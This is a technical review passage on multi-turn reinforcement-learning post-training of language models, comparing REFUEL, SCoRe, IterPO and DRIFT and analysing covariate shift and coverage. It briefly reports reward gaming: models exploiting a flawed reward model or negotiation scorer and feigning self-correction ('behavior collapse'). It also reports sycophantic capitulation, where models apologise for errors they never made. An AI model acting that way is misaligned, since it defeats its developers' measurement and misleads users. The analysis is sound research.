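The condition is weaker than the usual one for the natural policy gradient, an older algorithm that measures its steps by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. For policies of the form $\pi(y\mid s)\propto \exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,y))$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features, the standard analysis of the natural policy gradient requires a linear function of the features to match the Q-values themselves. For REFUEL, the function only has to match them up to $g(s)$.

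Gao and colleagues prove that the difference exists with an example in which two replies both earn a reward of 1 and have features $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Any linear function of these features gives the replies opposite values, so it cannot give both of them 1, and its average squared error is at least 1. A linear function can fit the difference between the rewards exactly, because that difference is zero. In a conversation, $g$ could be the effect of an angry user who will give a low rating whatever the assistant replies. Subtracting the average Q-value for each history, as many versions of the natural policy gradient do, also removes such effects, but it fixes $g$ to that average, whereas REFUEL's condition leaves $g$ free.

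REBEL also has a computational advantage over the natural policy gradient, which requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, or $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries for an 8-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues show that a natural policy gradient update is equivalent to a single approximate step on REBEL's loss, which ordinary gradient descent can minimize without the matrix.

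The comparison covers only policies that are linear in fixed features. For a transformer, it is still an assumption that every ideal update lies close to the model class, though this is plausible for a large network and small steps. The class must also approximate the intermediate policies that training passes through, not just contain one excellent policy.

### Coverage with a uniform and a pretrained start

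For a fixed $\epsilon$ and fixed coverage, the bound grows only linearly with $H$. But $C_s$ is a ratio of history probabilities, which multiply from turn to turn as they did for offline data. REFUEL therefore still needs its conversations to cover the policy it is meant to match.

The uniform starting policy makes this requirement impossible to meet for language. With replies of only ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, $Y = 10^{30}$, so the uniform policy gives any particular reply with probability $10^{-30}$. If $\pi^*$ gives one good reply 10% of the time at each turn, the ratio between the two probabilities is $10^{29}$ per turn, and $C_sC_y$ reaches $10^{145}$ over a five-turn conversation. The first term is also far too large. With $H = 5$ and $M = 1$, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 690,000 rounds. After two rounds it is 59, although no policy can lose more than 1 if the final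 reward lies between 0 and 1.

Gao and colleagues reply that the ratios concern the policies that training actually produces, and that a pretrained language model may already cover a good policy. The theorem assumes a uniform starting policy, but its proof can be adapted to a pretrained one. The proof uses $\ln Y$ only as an upper bound on the initial distance $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_1)$, so the actual distance can replace it.

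How much this helps depends on the comparison policy. Suppose the starting model gives a good reply 20% of the time after any conversation history, and let $\pi^*$ be the same model restricted to its good replies. Each good reply, however it is worded, is five times as likely under $\pi^*$, so $C_y = 5$ at the start and the initial distance per turn is only $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. The table assumes coverage does not get worse during training. Its last column gives the largest regression error that keeps the second term of the bound at 0.1.

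| Turns ($H$) | $C_sC_y$, uniform start | $C_sC_y$, pretrained start | Largest $\epsilon$ with the pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{29}$ | 5 | 0.004 |
| 2 | $10^{58}$ | 25 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | $10^{87}$ | 125 | 0.00002 |
| 5 | $10^{145}$ | 3,125 | 0.0000003 |

The linear regression with 64,000 pairs had an error of 0.00125, which would be small enough for one turn but about 5,000 times too large for five. So the reply avoids the absurd numbers, but the exponential growth remains. A $\pi^*$ that differs from the starting model in only a few situations would be much easier to cover, but the theorem would then guarantee a correspondingly smaller improvement.

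Coverage can also get worse during training. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that adjusts a policy to increase expected reward, can make the best reply exponentially rare while the expected reward keeps rising. This can happen even if the starting model gives the best reply about one time in six. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement is also too weak to keep the best reply from becoming rare.

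Their remedy is to measure the penalty from the most recent policy, as REBEL and REFUEL already do. With exact updates, the probability of the best replies then never falls. Huang and colleagues prove that REBEL, with both replies drawn from the current model, can start from a pretrained model and reach a nearly optimal policy using resources that grow only polynomially with the model's initial coverage. Coverage is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the total probability of all the best replies to a prompt, however that probability is split among different wordings. If $p$ starts at 20%, $\eta = 1$ and each regression is accurate enough, 24 rounds bring the policy within 0.1 of the optimum.

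This is a much better justification for a pretrained start, but only for single replies. It assumes that policies and rewards are linear in fixed features and that a reply's reward stays the same throughout training. In REFUEL, a reply's Q-value changes with the model's behavior in later turns. An assistant that cannot yet make good use of the answer to a clarifying question may learn to stop asking, which makes it harder to reach a policy that asks and then answers well. The proof for REBEL does not address this case.

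Experiments with single replies support the idea that the starting model matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that had almost no chance of producing a target behavior failed to learn it when rewarded only for complete success. In another test, a model that had first trained on the correct derivation soon reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case any method that learns from final scores may need exponentially many of them to improve much on its base model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) similarly concludes that sampling several replies and keeping the best can succeed only if the pretrained model covers good replies well enough.

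Gao and colleagues likewise caution against expecting REFUEL to find the best policy overall, because it does not deliberately explore. For example, if the model never tries to recover from a misunderstanding by asking the user to start again, no pair of continuations will show whether that works.

Fresh conversations do provide a check on the model's own mistakes. In the example with three replies, DPO could put 9.5% of the probability on a reply that no recorded comparison contained, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. If a REFUEL update did the same, about 18% of the pairs from that history in the next round would contain the new reply. If the reward model then gave it a low score, the next update would reduce its probability. Similarly, the more often the model reaches a bad history of its own making, the more training it gets on how to reply there.

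### What REFUEL requires in place of a dataset

REFUEL replaces a fixed dataset of conversations rather than repairing it. The version with a simulated user keeps only the opening messages from the recorded conversations. Its updates don't use the recorded replies, the users' later messages or the preference labels. Human preferences enter through the reward model, which developers must already have trained on other comparisons.

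A developer who has only a chat log and its labels cannot run REFUEL, because the method needs a user who can reply to whatever the model says and restart the conversation from an earlier message. In practice, another language model has to simulate that user. The guarantee then applies to conversations with the simulated user, and any difference between simulated and real users is a new source of error.

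Gao and colleagues also tested a version without a simulated user, in which the assistant writes new replies to a fixed list of questions from a recorded conversation. This keeps the assistant's side of the history on-policy and uses real people's questions. But the questions don't depend on the new replies, so a user who is misunderstood at turn two still asks the recorded question at turn three. As a result, the model isn't trained on the objections and corrections that its own mistakes would provoke.

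REFUEL also requires a score for the whole conversation. The theorem treats this score as the true reward, so $\epsilon$ measures only how well the policy fits the scores, not whether the scores are right. If the reward model gives higher scores to long conversations full of confident answers, REFUEL will learn to produce them, and the high scores of its new conversations will make training appear successful.

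Recorded data could still supplement the new conversations. REBEL allows one reply in each pair to come from a dataset while the current model writes the other. Its theorem then requires the dataset to cover the comparison policy. This would help if the dataset contained good replies that the model rarely gives. Gao and colleagues expect the same extension to be straightforward for REFUEL, but each recorded reply would still need a new continuation of the conversation, with a user to respond and a reward model to score the result.

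## Experiments that change the source of the history

Gao and colleagues tested how much a model loses by training on histories it would not produce. They trained the same model in several ways, varying the source of the history, the source of the compared replies and the turns that training covered. In a study of self-correction, researchers at Google DeepMind scored a single model on recorded histories and on histories it produced itself. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are evidence about the mechanism and not about how well current systems converse.

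### A grid of training runs

Every run in the main REFUEL experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The opening messages came from UltraInteract, a dataset of mostly reasoning problems. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulated the user, and ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the conversations.

For the test, each trained model held five-turn conversations with the simulated user, starting from 500 opening messages kept out of training. GPT-4 compared these conversations, at each length from one to five turns, with those the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had held from the same openings. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement on the starting model.

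Gao and colleagues added a set-up called multi-turn mixed to the three last-turn ones. It cuts a recorded conversation at a random turn, where the current model writes two replies and continues the conversation from each to the end. REFUEL does the same with histories that the current model generated by talking with the simulated user. The table shows win rates averaged over the five turns. REFUEL is in the REBEL column because it uses the same squared loss.

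| History | Compared replies | Trained turns | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recorded | recorded | last | 45.76 | 46.72 |
| recorded | current model | last | 51.64 | 51.52 |
| current model | current model | last | 53.68 | 54.24 |
| recorded | current model | any | 52.72 | 54.18 |
| current model | current model | any | – | 56.32 (REFUEL, round 1) |

Training on recorded replies made the model worse. Switching to fresh replies gave the biggest improvement, raising the average by 5.9 points for DPO and 4.8 for REBEL. Switching to fresh histories as well added another 2.0 points for DPO and 2.7 for REBEL. The comparison between recorded and fresh replies is rough, because the runs on recorded replies used 205,000 pairs, 77% of them from single-exchange conversations, while the others used about 64,000 pairs with more long conversations.

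In the REBEL column, the effects of the history and of the trained turns are nearly additive. Using the model's own histories instead of recorded ones adds 2.7 points when only the last turn is trained and 2.1 when any turn can be. Training any turn instead of only the last adds 2.7 points on recorded histories and 2.1 on the model's own. About half of REFUEL's advantage over last-turn mixed training therefore comes from scoring a reply by how the conversation ends, not from addressing covariate shift.

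### REFUEL against multi-turn mixed

Multi-turn mixed, trained with the REBEL loss, is the closest match to REFUEL because the two differ mainly in the roll-in. The next table compares them turn by turn. Its last two columns show the distribution of training pairs over the turns, calculated from the conversation lengths Gao and colleagues report.

| Turn | Multi-turn mixed | REFUEL, round 1 | Difference | Pairs at this turn, mixed | Pairs at this turn, REFUEL |
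|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 54.6 | −3.7 | 72% | 46% |
| 2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | +0.4 | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 53.8 | 57.8 | +4.0 | 7% | 16% |
| 4 | 51.0 | 56.2 | +5.2 | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 54.6 | 59.4 | +4.8 | 0.6% | 4.0% |

The covariate-shift argument predicts this kind of growth, with no direct effect at the first turn and a tendency to increase after it.

The numbers are noisy, though. With 500 verdicts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such rates has one of about 3.2 points if their errors are independent. None of the five differences reaches two standard errors. The trend is somewhat better evidence, since a straight line through the differences rises by 2.2 points per turn, roughly twice its standard error if we treat the turns as independent. They aren't quite independent, because the same conversations supply all five verdicts.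 These standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. Gao and colleagues report one result per method, and a repeat with another random seed might come out differently.

Even if the trend is real, it may be caused by differences in conversation length rather than by the source of the assistant's earlier turns. More than half of the recorded conversations have a single exchange, while REFUEL's simulated ones are spread evenly between one and five turns. REFUEL therefore had over six times as many training pairs at turn five as the recorded data provided, but only about two-thirds as many at turn one. Training on more late turns and fewer first turns might well produce the same pattern.

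Another comparison in the grid suggests that practice is not the whole explanation. Last-turn mixed had about five times as many pairs at turn five as multi-turn mixed, yet with the REBEL loss its win rate there was 6.2 points lower. The same comparison weakens the trend as evidence for covariate shift, because it shows that a gap can also widen from turn to turn when replies are trained for their long-term effect. Multi-turn mixed and last-turn mixed both used recorded histories, but the difference in win rate between them still moved in favor of multi-turn mixed, from −1.7 points at turn one to +2.0, +2.2, +4.6 and +6.2 points at the next four turns.

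The step size differed too. Gao and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000 for multi-turn mixed, ten times its value in REFUEL's first round.

The user's side of the history is a more serious problem, because recorded histories contain recorded user messages as well as recorded replies. In UltraInteract, a user message can be a step-by-step critique of the assistant's errors, whereas Gao and colleagues instructed their simulated user to think of the next question to ask. REFUEL trained on histories full of this simulated user's questions and was tested with the same user, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with that user rather than from practice with its own earlier replies. The grid cannot separate these two explanations, but an experiment could do so by training on conversations between a different assistant and the same simulated user.

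REFUEL's advantage also depends on conversation length. Gao and colleagues give a second set of averages, weighted by conversation length, in which REFUEL leads multi-turn mixed by 56.3% to 55.9%. But they weight each method by the lengths in its own training data, so long conversations count for much more in REFUEL's average. If both methods are weighted by the lengths in the recorded data, REFUEL falls to 55.0% after the first round and 55.5% after the second, slightly behind multi-turn mixed, because its gains are in long conversations and most of the recorded ones are short.

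### One round of collection did most of the work

Because Gao and colleagues collected each round's conversations before updating the model, the "current model" in the first round was still the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model that averaged 56.3% had therefore trained on a fixed set of histories, collected once from that original model. For the second round, they collected new conversations with the trained model, and the average rose by only 0.3 points, to 56.64%.

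Most of the benefit, if it is real, came from replacing other systems' histories with those of the model about to be trained. This suggests that histories may not need to be collected continually. Two rounds are too few to show whether that would hold in a long training run, in which the model would change more.

Gao and colleagues also stress that their 8-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in conversations of more than three turns. GPT-4 did not compare the two directly, but judged each against the common opponent. The first-round model won 56.2% at turn four and 59.4% at turn five, while the larger model won 53.0% and 55.4%. The leads of 3.2 and 4.0 points are again close to the noise, and the larger model was well ahead over all five turns, at 61.2%.

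The published sample conversations show that mistakes can persist after on-policy training. In one, the user asks how many square tiles will cover a floor of 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. The REFUEL model converts the second length to 877 cm instead of 777 and bases all five of its replies on the resulting area. The simulated user never questions this and keeps asking about other tile sizes. Gao and colleagues chose the conversation to show that REFUEL gives concise answers and doesn't repeat earlier calculations. It does show this, but repeating a calculation here might have exposed the error. In another sample, the model works out a population of 1.4 million for a puzzle, recalls it in the next reply as 14 million, and uses the wrong figure in a further comparison. Two conversations can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a model learns little about correcting its mistakes by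 training on its own histories if the user in them never objects.

### Do on-policy histories consistently win?

Gao and colleagues conclude that methods with on-policy histories "consistently outperform" those with recorded ones. This holds for REFUEL's average and for last-turn online training compared with last-turn mixed, with either DPO or REBEL. But they also extend the claim to last-turn online compared with multi-turn mixed, where the results are inconsistent.

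| Loss | Last-turn online (own histories) | Multi-turn mixed (recorded histories) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.68 | 52.72 | +0.96 |
| REBEL | 54.24 | 54.18 | +0.06 |
| RLOO | 48.00 | 50.20 | −2.20 |

RLOO is a simple policy-gradient method that compares each sampled reply's score with the average score of the others. Under RLOO, the model trained on its own histories did worse than the one trained on recorded histories, and even worse than the untrained model. The standard error of these differences is between 1.4 and 3.2 points, depending on how strongly the five verdicts on a conversation are correlated. DPO's small advantage and RLOO's disadvantage could both be due to chance, and REBEL's result is a tie.

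The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the history in any case, because multi-turn mixed also benefits from training on any turn. Comparing last-turn online with last-turn mixed is fairer, and for REBEL these two runs also share the same $\eta$. The differences at turns one to five are −4.8, +0.4, +2.6, +6.0 and +9.4 points for REBEL, and +0.6, +1.2, +1.4, +3.4 and +3.6 for DPO. Both series rise, as REFUEL's does. The 9.4-point gap is about three standard errors and is the strongest single result in the grid for the covariate-shift argument. However, the conversation lengths differ here too, with five-turn conversations making up 20% of the data for last-turn online and 3.2% for last-turn mixed. The two runs also again had different users in their histories.

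The comparisons point in the same direction more often than chance would easily explain. They suggest that training on histories similar to those in the test helps modestly, mostly in later turns. They do not show how much of this benefit depends on the assistant having written its own turns in those histories.

### With the user's questions fixed in advance

The second set of experiments removes some of these differences. It uses the version of REFUEL without a simulated user, so conversations follow recorded lists of questions in both training and testing. Gao and colleagues used Anthropic's HH data and UltraInteract, updated only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and took their scores from a different reward model, FsfairX. They list one group of settings per dataset, with $\eta = 1$ throughout, and one distribution of conversation lengths. GPT-4 judged 500 whole conversations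 per method against those of the untrained model.

| Method | History in training | Trained turns | Win rate, HH | Win rate, UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-turn mixed | recorded | last | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Last-turn online | current model | last | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| Multi-turn mixed | recorded | any | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | current model | any | 82.8 | 79.6 |

On the HH data, REFUEL leads multi-turn mixed by 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. This comparison is better controlled than the main experiment's, since the lengths, the step size and the users' questions are the same. However, it omits part of the effect at issue, because fixed questions don't react to the model's mistakes. Also, about 31% of the HH conversations have a single exchange, so the source of the history makes no direct difference in them. When training covers only the last turn, using the model's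 own histories adds just 0.6 points.

On UltraInteract, the gap between REFUEL and multi-turn mixed is 45.2 points, too large to be noise. But the source of the histories can't be the only reason multi-turn mixed ended up much worse than the untrained model. Last-turn mixed also used recorded histories from the same dataset, and it reached 70.4%. Multi-turn mixed averaged 54.18% on UltraInteract in the main experiment, and on the HH data it did nearly as well as the other methods.

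Gao and colleagues don't explain the collapse of multi-turn mixed in the main text or the appendices. In discussing the training curves, they say only that last-turn mixed improves faster at first and that REFUEL overtakes it later. The squared loss is not the cause, because multi-turn mixed also collapsed with RLOO, to 33.3%. Excessive drift from the starting model doesn't explain it either. Multi-turn mixed had a KL divergence of 61 from that model, the lowest of the four methods, while REFUEL's was 93. Like GPT-4, the reward model rated multi-turn mixed poorly, with a score of −0.25, while the other methods scored between 0.82 and 0.93.

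One of the published examples suggests a possible cause. A cyclist who rides at 10 km/h arrives at 2 pm, and at 15 km/h he arrives at noon. The user asks what speed would get him there at 1 pm. The correct answer is 12 km/h, but the model answers 20. In the next recorded message, the user criticizes a different reply, objecting among other things that the assistant counted noon to 1 pm as three hours. The model never did this, but it apologizes, agrees that it made these errors, and answers 30.

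In multi-turn mixed, such critiques fit the replies only up to the point where the conversation is cut. After that, the model writes new replies but the critiques stay the same. The model may therefore have learned something odd about criticism from the rewards. But REFUEL's conversations contain such mismatches from the first critique onward, and REFUEL did best. A fault in the data processing or code shared by both multi-turn mixed runs is at least as likely. Until someone finds the cause, the 45-point gap should not count as a measurement of covariate shift.

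The remaining UltraInteract comparison is between the two last-turn methods, where the one that uses the model's own histories leads by 3.0 points, about one standard error. REFUEL also leads last-turn online by 6.2 points, a little over two standard errors, but both methods use the model's own histories, so this lead is evidence for training on any turn rather than only the last.

### One model, two kinds of history

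Comparing training runs detects covariate shift indirectly. A direct way is to score one model on recorded histories and on its own, which is how the gap $G_h$ is defined. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) does this with very short conversations. The model solves a mathematics problem, receives a message saying that the solution might contain an error and asking for a corrected version, and answers again. The message is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, and there is no simulated user, so for a given problem only the model's first attempt can change the history.

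Kumar and colleagues sampled many solutions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired wrong solutions with right ones, and fine-tuned the same model to write the right solution after the wrong one. During training, they measured how accurately the model corrected first attempts by the initial model and first attempts it had just written itself. Its accuracy on the initial model's attempts rose clearly on the training problems and slightly on new ones, but its accuracy on its own attempts fell substantially. They attribute this to distribution shift, and the pattern matches what the theory predicts. Because the training data came from the initial model itself, a modest amount of fine-tuning was enough to open the gap.

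Their other results complicate this finding. On 500 test problems, the initial model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After fine-tuning, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The fine-tuned model corrected a wrong answer on 5.4% of all problems, up from 4.6%, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3.6%, down from 15.8%. By these figures, it was better at revising its own work. Kumar and colleagues do not reconcile this with the falling curve, which may be based on a different measure or different problems.

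The training pairs also differ from use in that every first attempt in them is wrong, while about half of the model's own are right. The pairs therefore contain no examples of when to leave an answer alone. Adding pairs in which both attempts are correct caused the opposite problem, and the model then left the result of every test problem unchanged.

A second experiment, with Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming tasks, has published figures. It includes both a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, and a self-correction test on the 164 problems of HumanEval. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Kumar and colleagues report. Their method, SCoRe, trains the model on its own attempts.

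| Model | PaLM 2's faulty programs repaired | Own wrong programs repaired | Own right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 47.3% | 13 of 76 | 8 of 88 |
| Fine-tuned on recorded corrections | 59.8% | 7 of 72 | 10 of 92 |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 25 of 78 | 5 of 86 |

The two trained models are almost equally good at repairing a fixed set of programs written by PaLM 2. But SCoRe repairs 32% of its own wrong programs, while the fine-tuned model repairs only 10% of its own, a difference too large to be chance. The fine-tuned model's decline from the initial 17% could be chance. A developer who tested only on PaLM 2's programs would have concluded that the methods were equivalent.

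The result may have causes other than covariate shift. PaLM 2's programs address different problems, and all of them are faulty, so a model that edits too readily cannot break a correct program. A model can also repair another model's mistake more easily when it could have solved the problem unaided. And we would not expect covariate shift alone to make training on Gemini's errors transfer so well to PaLM 2's errors but so badly to the model's own.

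### Own histories are not enough

Kumar and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own first attempts, which removes the shift in histories. Both attempts improved, but the second was no better than the first, because the model had learned to give its best answer first and then hardly change it. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as real self-correction and is easier to learn. They call this "behavior collapse" and conclude that on-policy data can fix distribution shift but not collapse.

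SCoRe deals with collapse in two stages.

1. Reward only the second attempt, with a strong KL penalty that keeps the first attempts close to the initial model's. The model then keeps making mistakes it can practise on.
2. Reward both attempts, and add ten times the change in correctness to the second reward. A repaired answer earns 11 points on the second attempt, an answer that was right both times earns 1, and a spoiled one loses 10.

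On the mathematics test, SCoRe's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. This gain of 4.4 points shrank to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts did better on the first attempt, at 61.8%, but fell to 59.4% on the second. SCoRe's advantage over fine-tuning on recorded corrections is therefore evidence for several changes together, including the on-policy histories.

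In some runs of the package, Kumar and colleagues also used recorded histories, adding first attempts sampled beforehand from the initial model. They report that this could help substantially, especially with little data. They explain that a model in training produces a narrow range of first attempts, and the older ones broaden coverage. This explanation is consistent with the coverage theorems.

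When Kumar and colleagues let the models revise their answers up to ten times, SCoRe's accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then leveled off. They suspect another shift, because the model had trained on two attempts and never on a history with five or six.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Gao and colleagues presented REFUEL at ICLR in April 2025 and released their code and trained models, but no independent group appears to have repeated the grid by December 2026. No one seems to have exactly repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison of fixed and self-generated first attempts either, although other researchers have tried SCoRe on different models.

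*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that SCoRe's first stage failed on small models. The KL term on the first attempt exploded, the reward fell toward zero and training collapsed. The proposed explanation is that small models rarely correct themselves to begin with. If so, a model's own histories are of little use until it can sometimes respond to them well, and the coverage requirement applies to replies too.

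Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, re-implemented SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. It improved the models' first answers, in line with the original result. They then tested the models in a situation SCoRe had not trained for, in which another model argued against an answer and the model under test had to decide whether to keep it. Before any training, Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer against a wrong challenge 53.3% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B 25.1%. After SCoRe, both gave up correct answers about as often as before. Each model wrote the assistant turns in its own history in both training and the test, but training used a neutral request to check for errors where the test used a confident argument, and the training did not carry over.

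Abbasloo and Cheng had more success when they made the model write the objections itself during training and rewarded it for judging them correctly. The resulting models gave up correct answers less often than conventionally trained ones when challenged by eleven frontier models that had taken no part in the training. The rate was 25.3 percentage points lower for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 points lower for Gemma-2 9B. Training histories that contain objections from one source can evidently prepare a model for objections from others.

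## Value regression and reweighting: cheaper proposals

Online reinforcement learning keeps a model's training histories current by generating new conversations with the model before every update, which is slow and takes a lot of compute. REFUEL collects new conversations only once per round, and two later proposals reduce this work further. IterPO learns a Q-function from recorded conversations and uses it to score new replies without continuing the conversations. DRIFT collects conversations once and gives the successful ones more weight in ordinary fine-tuning.

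### A Q-function as the reward model

*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that suggests replies for a business's staff to send, edit or ignore. The goal is an outcome such as a sale. REFUEL's paired continuations can't be collected here, because a real customer can't go back three messages and react to a different reply, but the business does know how each conversation ended.

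The ICLR 2026 version, *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, replaces PPO with GRPO, which samples several replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group average. A later version calls the method IterPO. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Deploy the current policy $\pi$ and record a batch of conversations with their outcomes.
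2. Turn every recorded reply into a training example, with the history and reply as the input and the conversation's final reward as the target. Fit a network $\hat Q$ to these examples by least squares.
3. Use the recorded histories as prompts. Let the model write new replies, score them with $\hat Q$, and train on the scores as in any single-turn problem.
4. Deploy the new policy and start again.

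Because $\pi$ finished all the recorded conversations, $\hat Q$ estimates $Q^\pi$, the value of a reply when the *old* policy continues the conversation after it. Step 3 needs no user, and existing single-turn training code can run it.

GRPO also removes some of the error in $\hat Q$. If $\hat Q$ overestimates every reply to a history by the same amount, subtracting the group's average cancels the error. Errors in the differences between replies remain, and these are hard to avoid because almost every history in the data has only one recorded reply. The network has to use other, similar conversations to learn what a different reply would have achieved, whereas REFUEL tries two replies to the same history.

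### Why one round is an approximate improvement

Suppose that in every possible history the new policy $\pi'$ chooses replies with at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's replies. Then $\pi'$ is at least as good over whole conversations. Replacing the old policy with the new one a turn at a time, as in the proof for DAgger, gives

$$\bar r(\pi') - \bar r(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim d_h^{\pi'}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,y)\Big]$$

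If no bracket is negative, the sum can't be negative either.

The histories in this formula come from the *new* policy, while step 3 trains on histories from the old one. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring an improvement in every history, but training only raises an average over the recorded ones. In the earlier example, misunderstandings made up 5% of recorded histories and 30% of the trained model's own. Suppose an update raises the average Q-value by 0.02 in ordinary histories and lowers it by 0.10 in misunderstandings. The overall average then rises by 0.014 on the recorded histories but falls by 0.016 on the new policy's histories. Covariate shift can therefore turn an apparent improvement into a decline within a single round.

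If $\hat Q$ is never off by more than $\epsilon_Q$, the true gain in a history is at least the estimated gain minus $2\epsilon_Q$. With $\epsilon_Q = 0.05$, an estimated gain of 0.12 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.02, but one of 0.08 doesn't guarantee any gain. The error limit must hold for every reply in every history, though developers can check $\hat Q$ only against recorded conversations. Jiang and colleagues prove a version of the result that includes errors in $\hat Q$ and a KL penalty. Their experiments omit the penalty, and without it their bound limits how much worse a round can make the policy but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

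### Why the estimates age

Suppose the model is a seller with an offer of 70% of the asking price. If it makes a counter-offer, the current model closes the deal 60% of the time, at 90% of the asking price on average. The Q-value of a counter-offer is then $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, so accepting is better. After some training, the model closes 95% of such deals, and a counter-offer is worth $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$. The old Q-function still gives it a value of 0.54, so further training on that function would only make the model accept more often.

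One can use a Q-function that is accurate for $\pi$ to show that a later policy is at least as good as $\pi$, but not that it is better than the policy from the previous update. As training continues, the model's replies also look less like the recorded ones, and training favors those that $\hat Q$ overrates. For both reasons, the method collects a new batch and refits $\hat Q$ from scratch in each round.

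Jiang and colleagues decided against estimating the Q-values of the best possible policy, although these would not become outdated as the policy being trained changes. Their reasons were that each training target would require a search for the best next reply, and that repeated improvements without new data would soon carry the policy far from the recorded conversations.

### Tests in six negotiations

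In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to negotiate with an untrained copy of itself. Each of the four rounds used 400 conversations. The final reward depended on the deal, was zero if there was no deal, and shrank by 10% with each turn. The table gives the average discounted reward in new scenarios across three training runs.

| Method | Sale price | Splitting money | Dividing items | Camping supplies | Job offer | Project terms |
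|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| KTO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Current turn's reward only | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

KTO labels every reply in a conversation as good if the parties agreed and bad if they didn't. The third row, the closest comparison, uses the same procedure as IterPO, but the target for each reply is only the reward earned at that turn, so the Q-function leaves out later rewards. IterPO's lead over this method is clearly larger than the noise only for project terms, where it is 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.02. For dividing items, the lead is 0.12, which is about two standard errors.

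For project terms, the scenario generator gives both parties their highest score for the first option on every issue, even though the prompts tell them their preferences probably conflict. A model can therefore get the best deal by always proposing the first options. The table shows each method at the round that scored best in training. After the last round, IterPO scored only 0.51 on project terms and led in four of the six tasks instead of five.

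The conversations are also too short to show much about compounding error. By the fourth round, they averaged three to five messages in most tasks, counting both sides and a scripted opening, so the trained model wrote only one or two replies. In a published example, the untrained model and its partner repeat score calculations for eleven messages and never agree. The trained model asks what its partner wants, proposes a split that suits both, and reaches a deal after four messages. It has sensibly learned to avoid long conversations, but we can't tell from these results how it would handle a long one.

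These tests don't isolate the effect of fresh histories, because all the methods received newly collected conversations in each round. The agreement rate in job negotiations rose from 84.0% to 91.2% after one round and to 97.8% after four, so the later rounds helped. But those rounds added more training as well as newer conversations. In the sale-price task, almost all the improvement in agreement came in the first round. Four rounds took between 3 and 27 hours on two A100 graphics processors, depending on the task.

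### DRIFT: weights from final rewards

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not use a Q-function. The model answers a problem, and an automatic checker decides whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, the model receives the fixed message "Incorrect. Please think again." and tries again, up to five attempts in all. The starting model generates 16 such conversations for each problem before training begins.

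The weights come from the same KL-penalized objective as DPO, applied to whole conversations. Let $\tau$ be a conversation, $R(\tau)$ its reward and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution of the starting model's conversations about a given problem. The best distribution under the objective is

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(\tau)/\beta}\big]$$

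Nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly. But a conversation from the starting model can stand in for one from $p^*$ if it counts $w(\tau) = p^*(\tau)/p_{\text{ref}}(\tau) = e^{R(\tau)/\beta}/Z$ times. Training therefore minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[-w(\tau)\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

which is ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each conversation. The average over the 16 conversations serves as an estimate of $Z$.

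In effect, this is behavior cloning with $p^*$ as the expert. The weighted conversations have the histories that $p^*$ would produce, so with enough data the weights correct the mismatch between the starting model and the ideal one. But the trained model still gets no practice with any new mistakes it makes.

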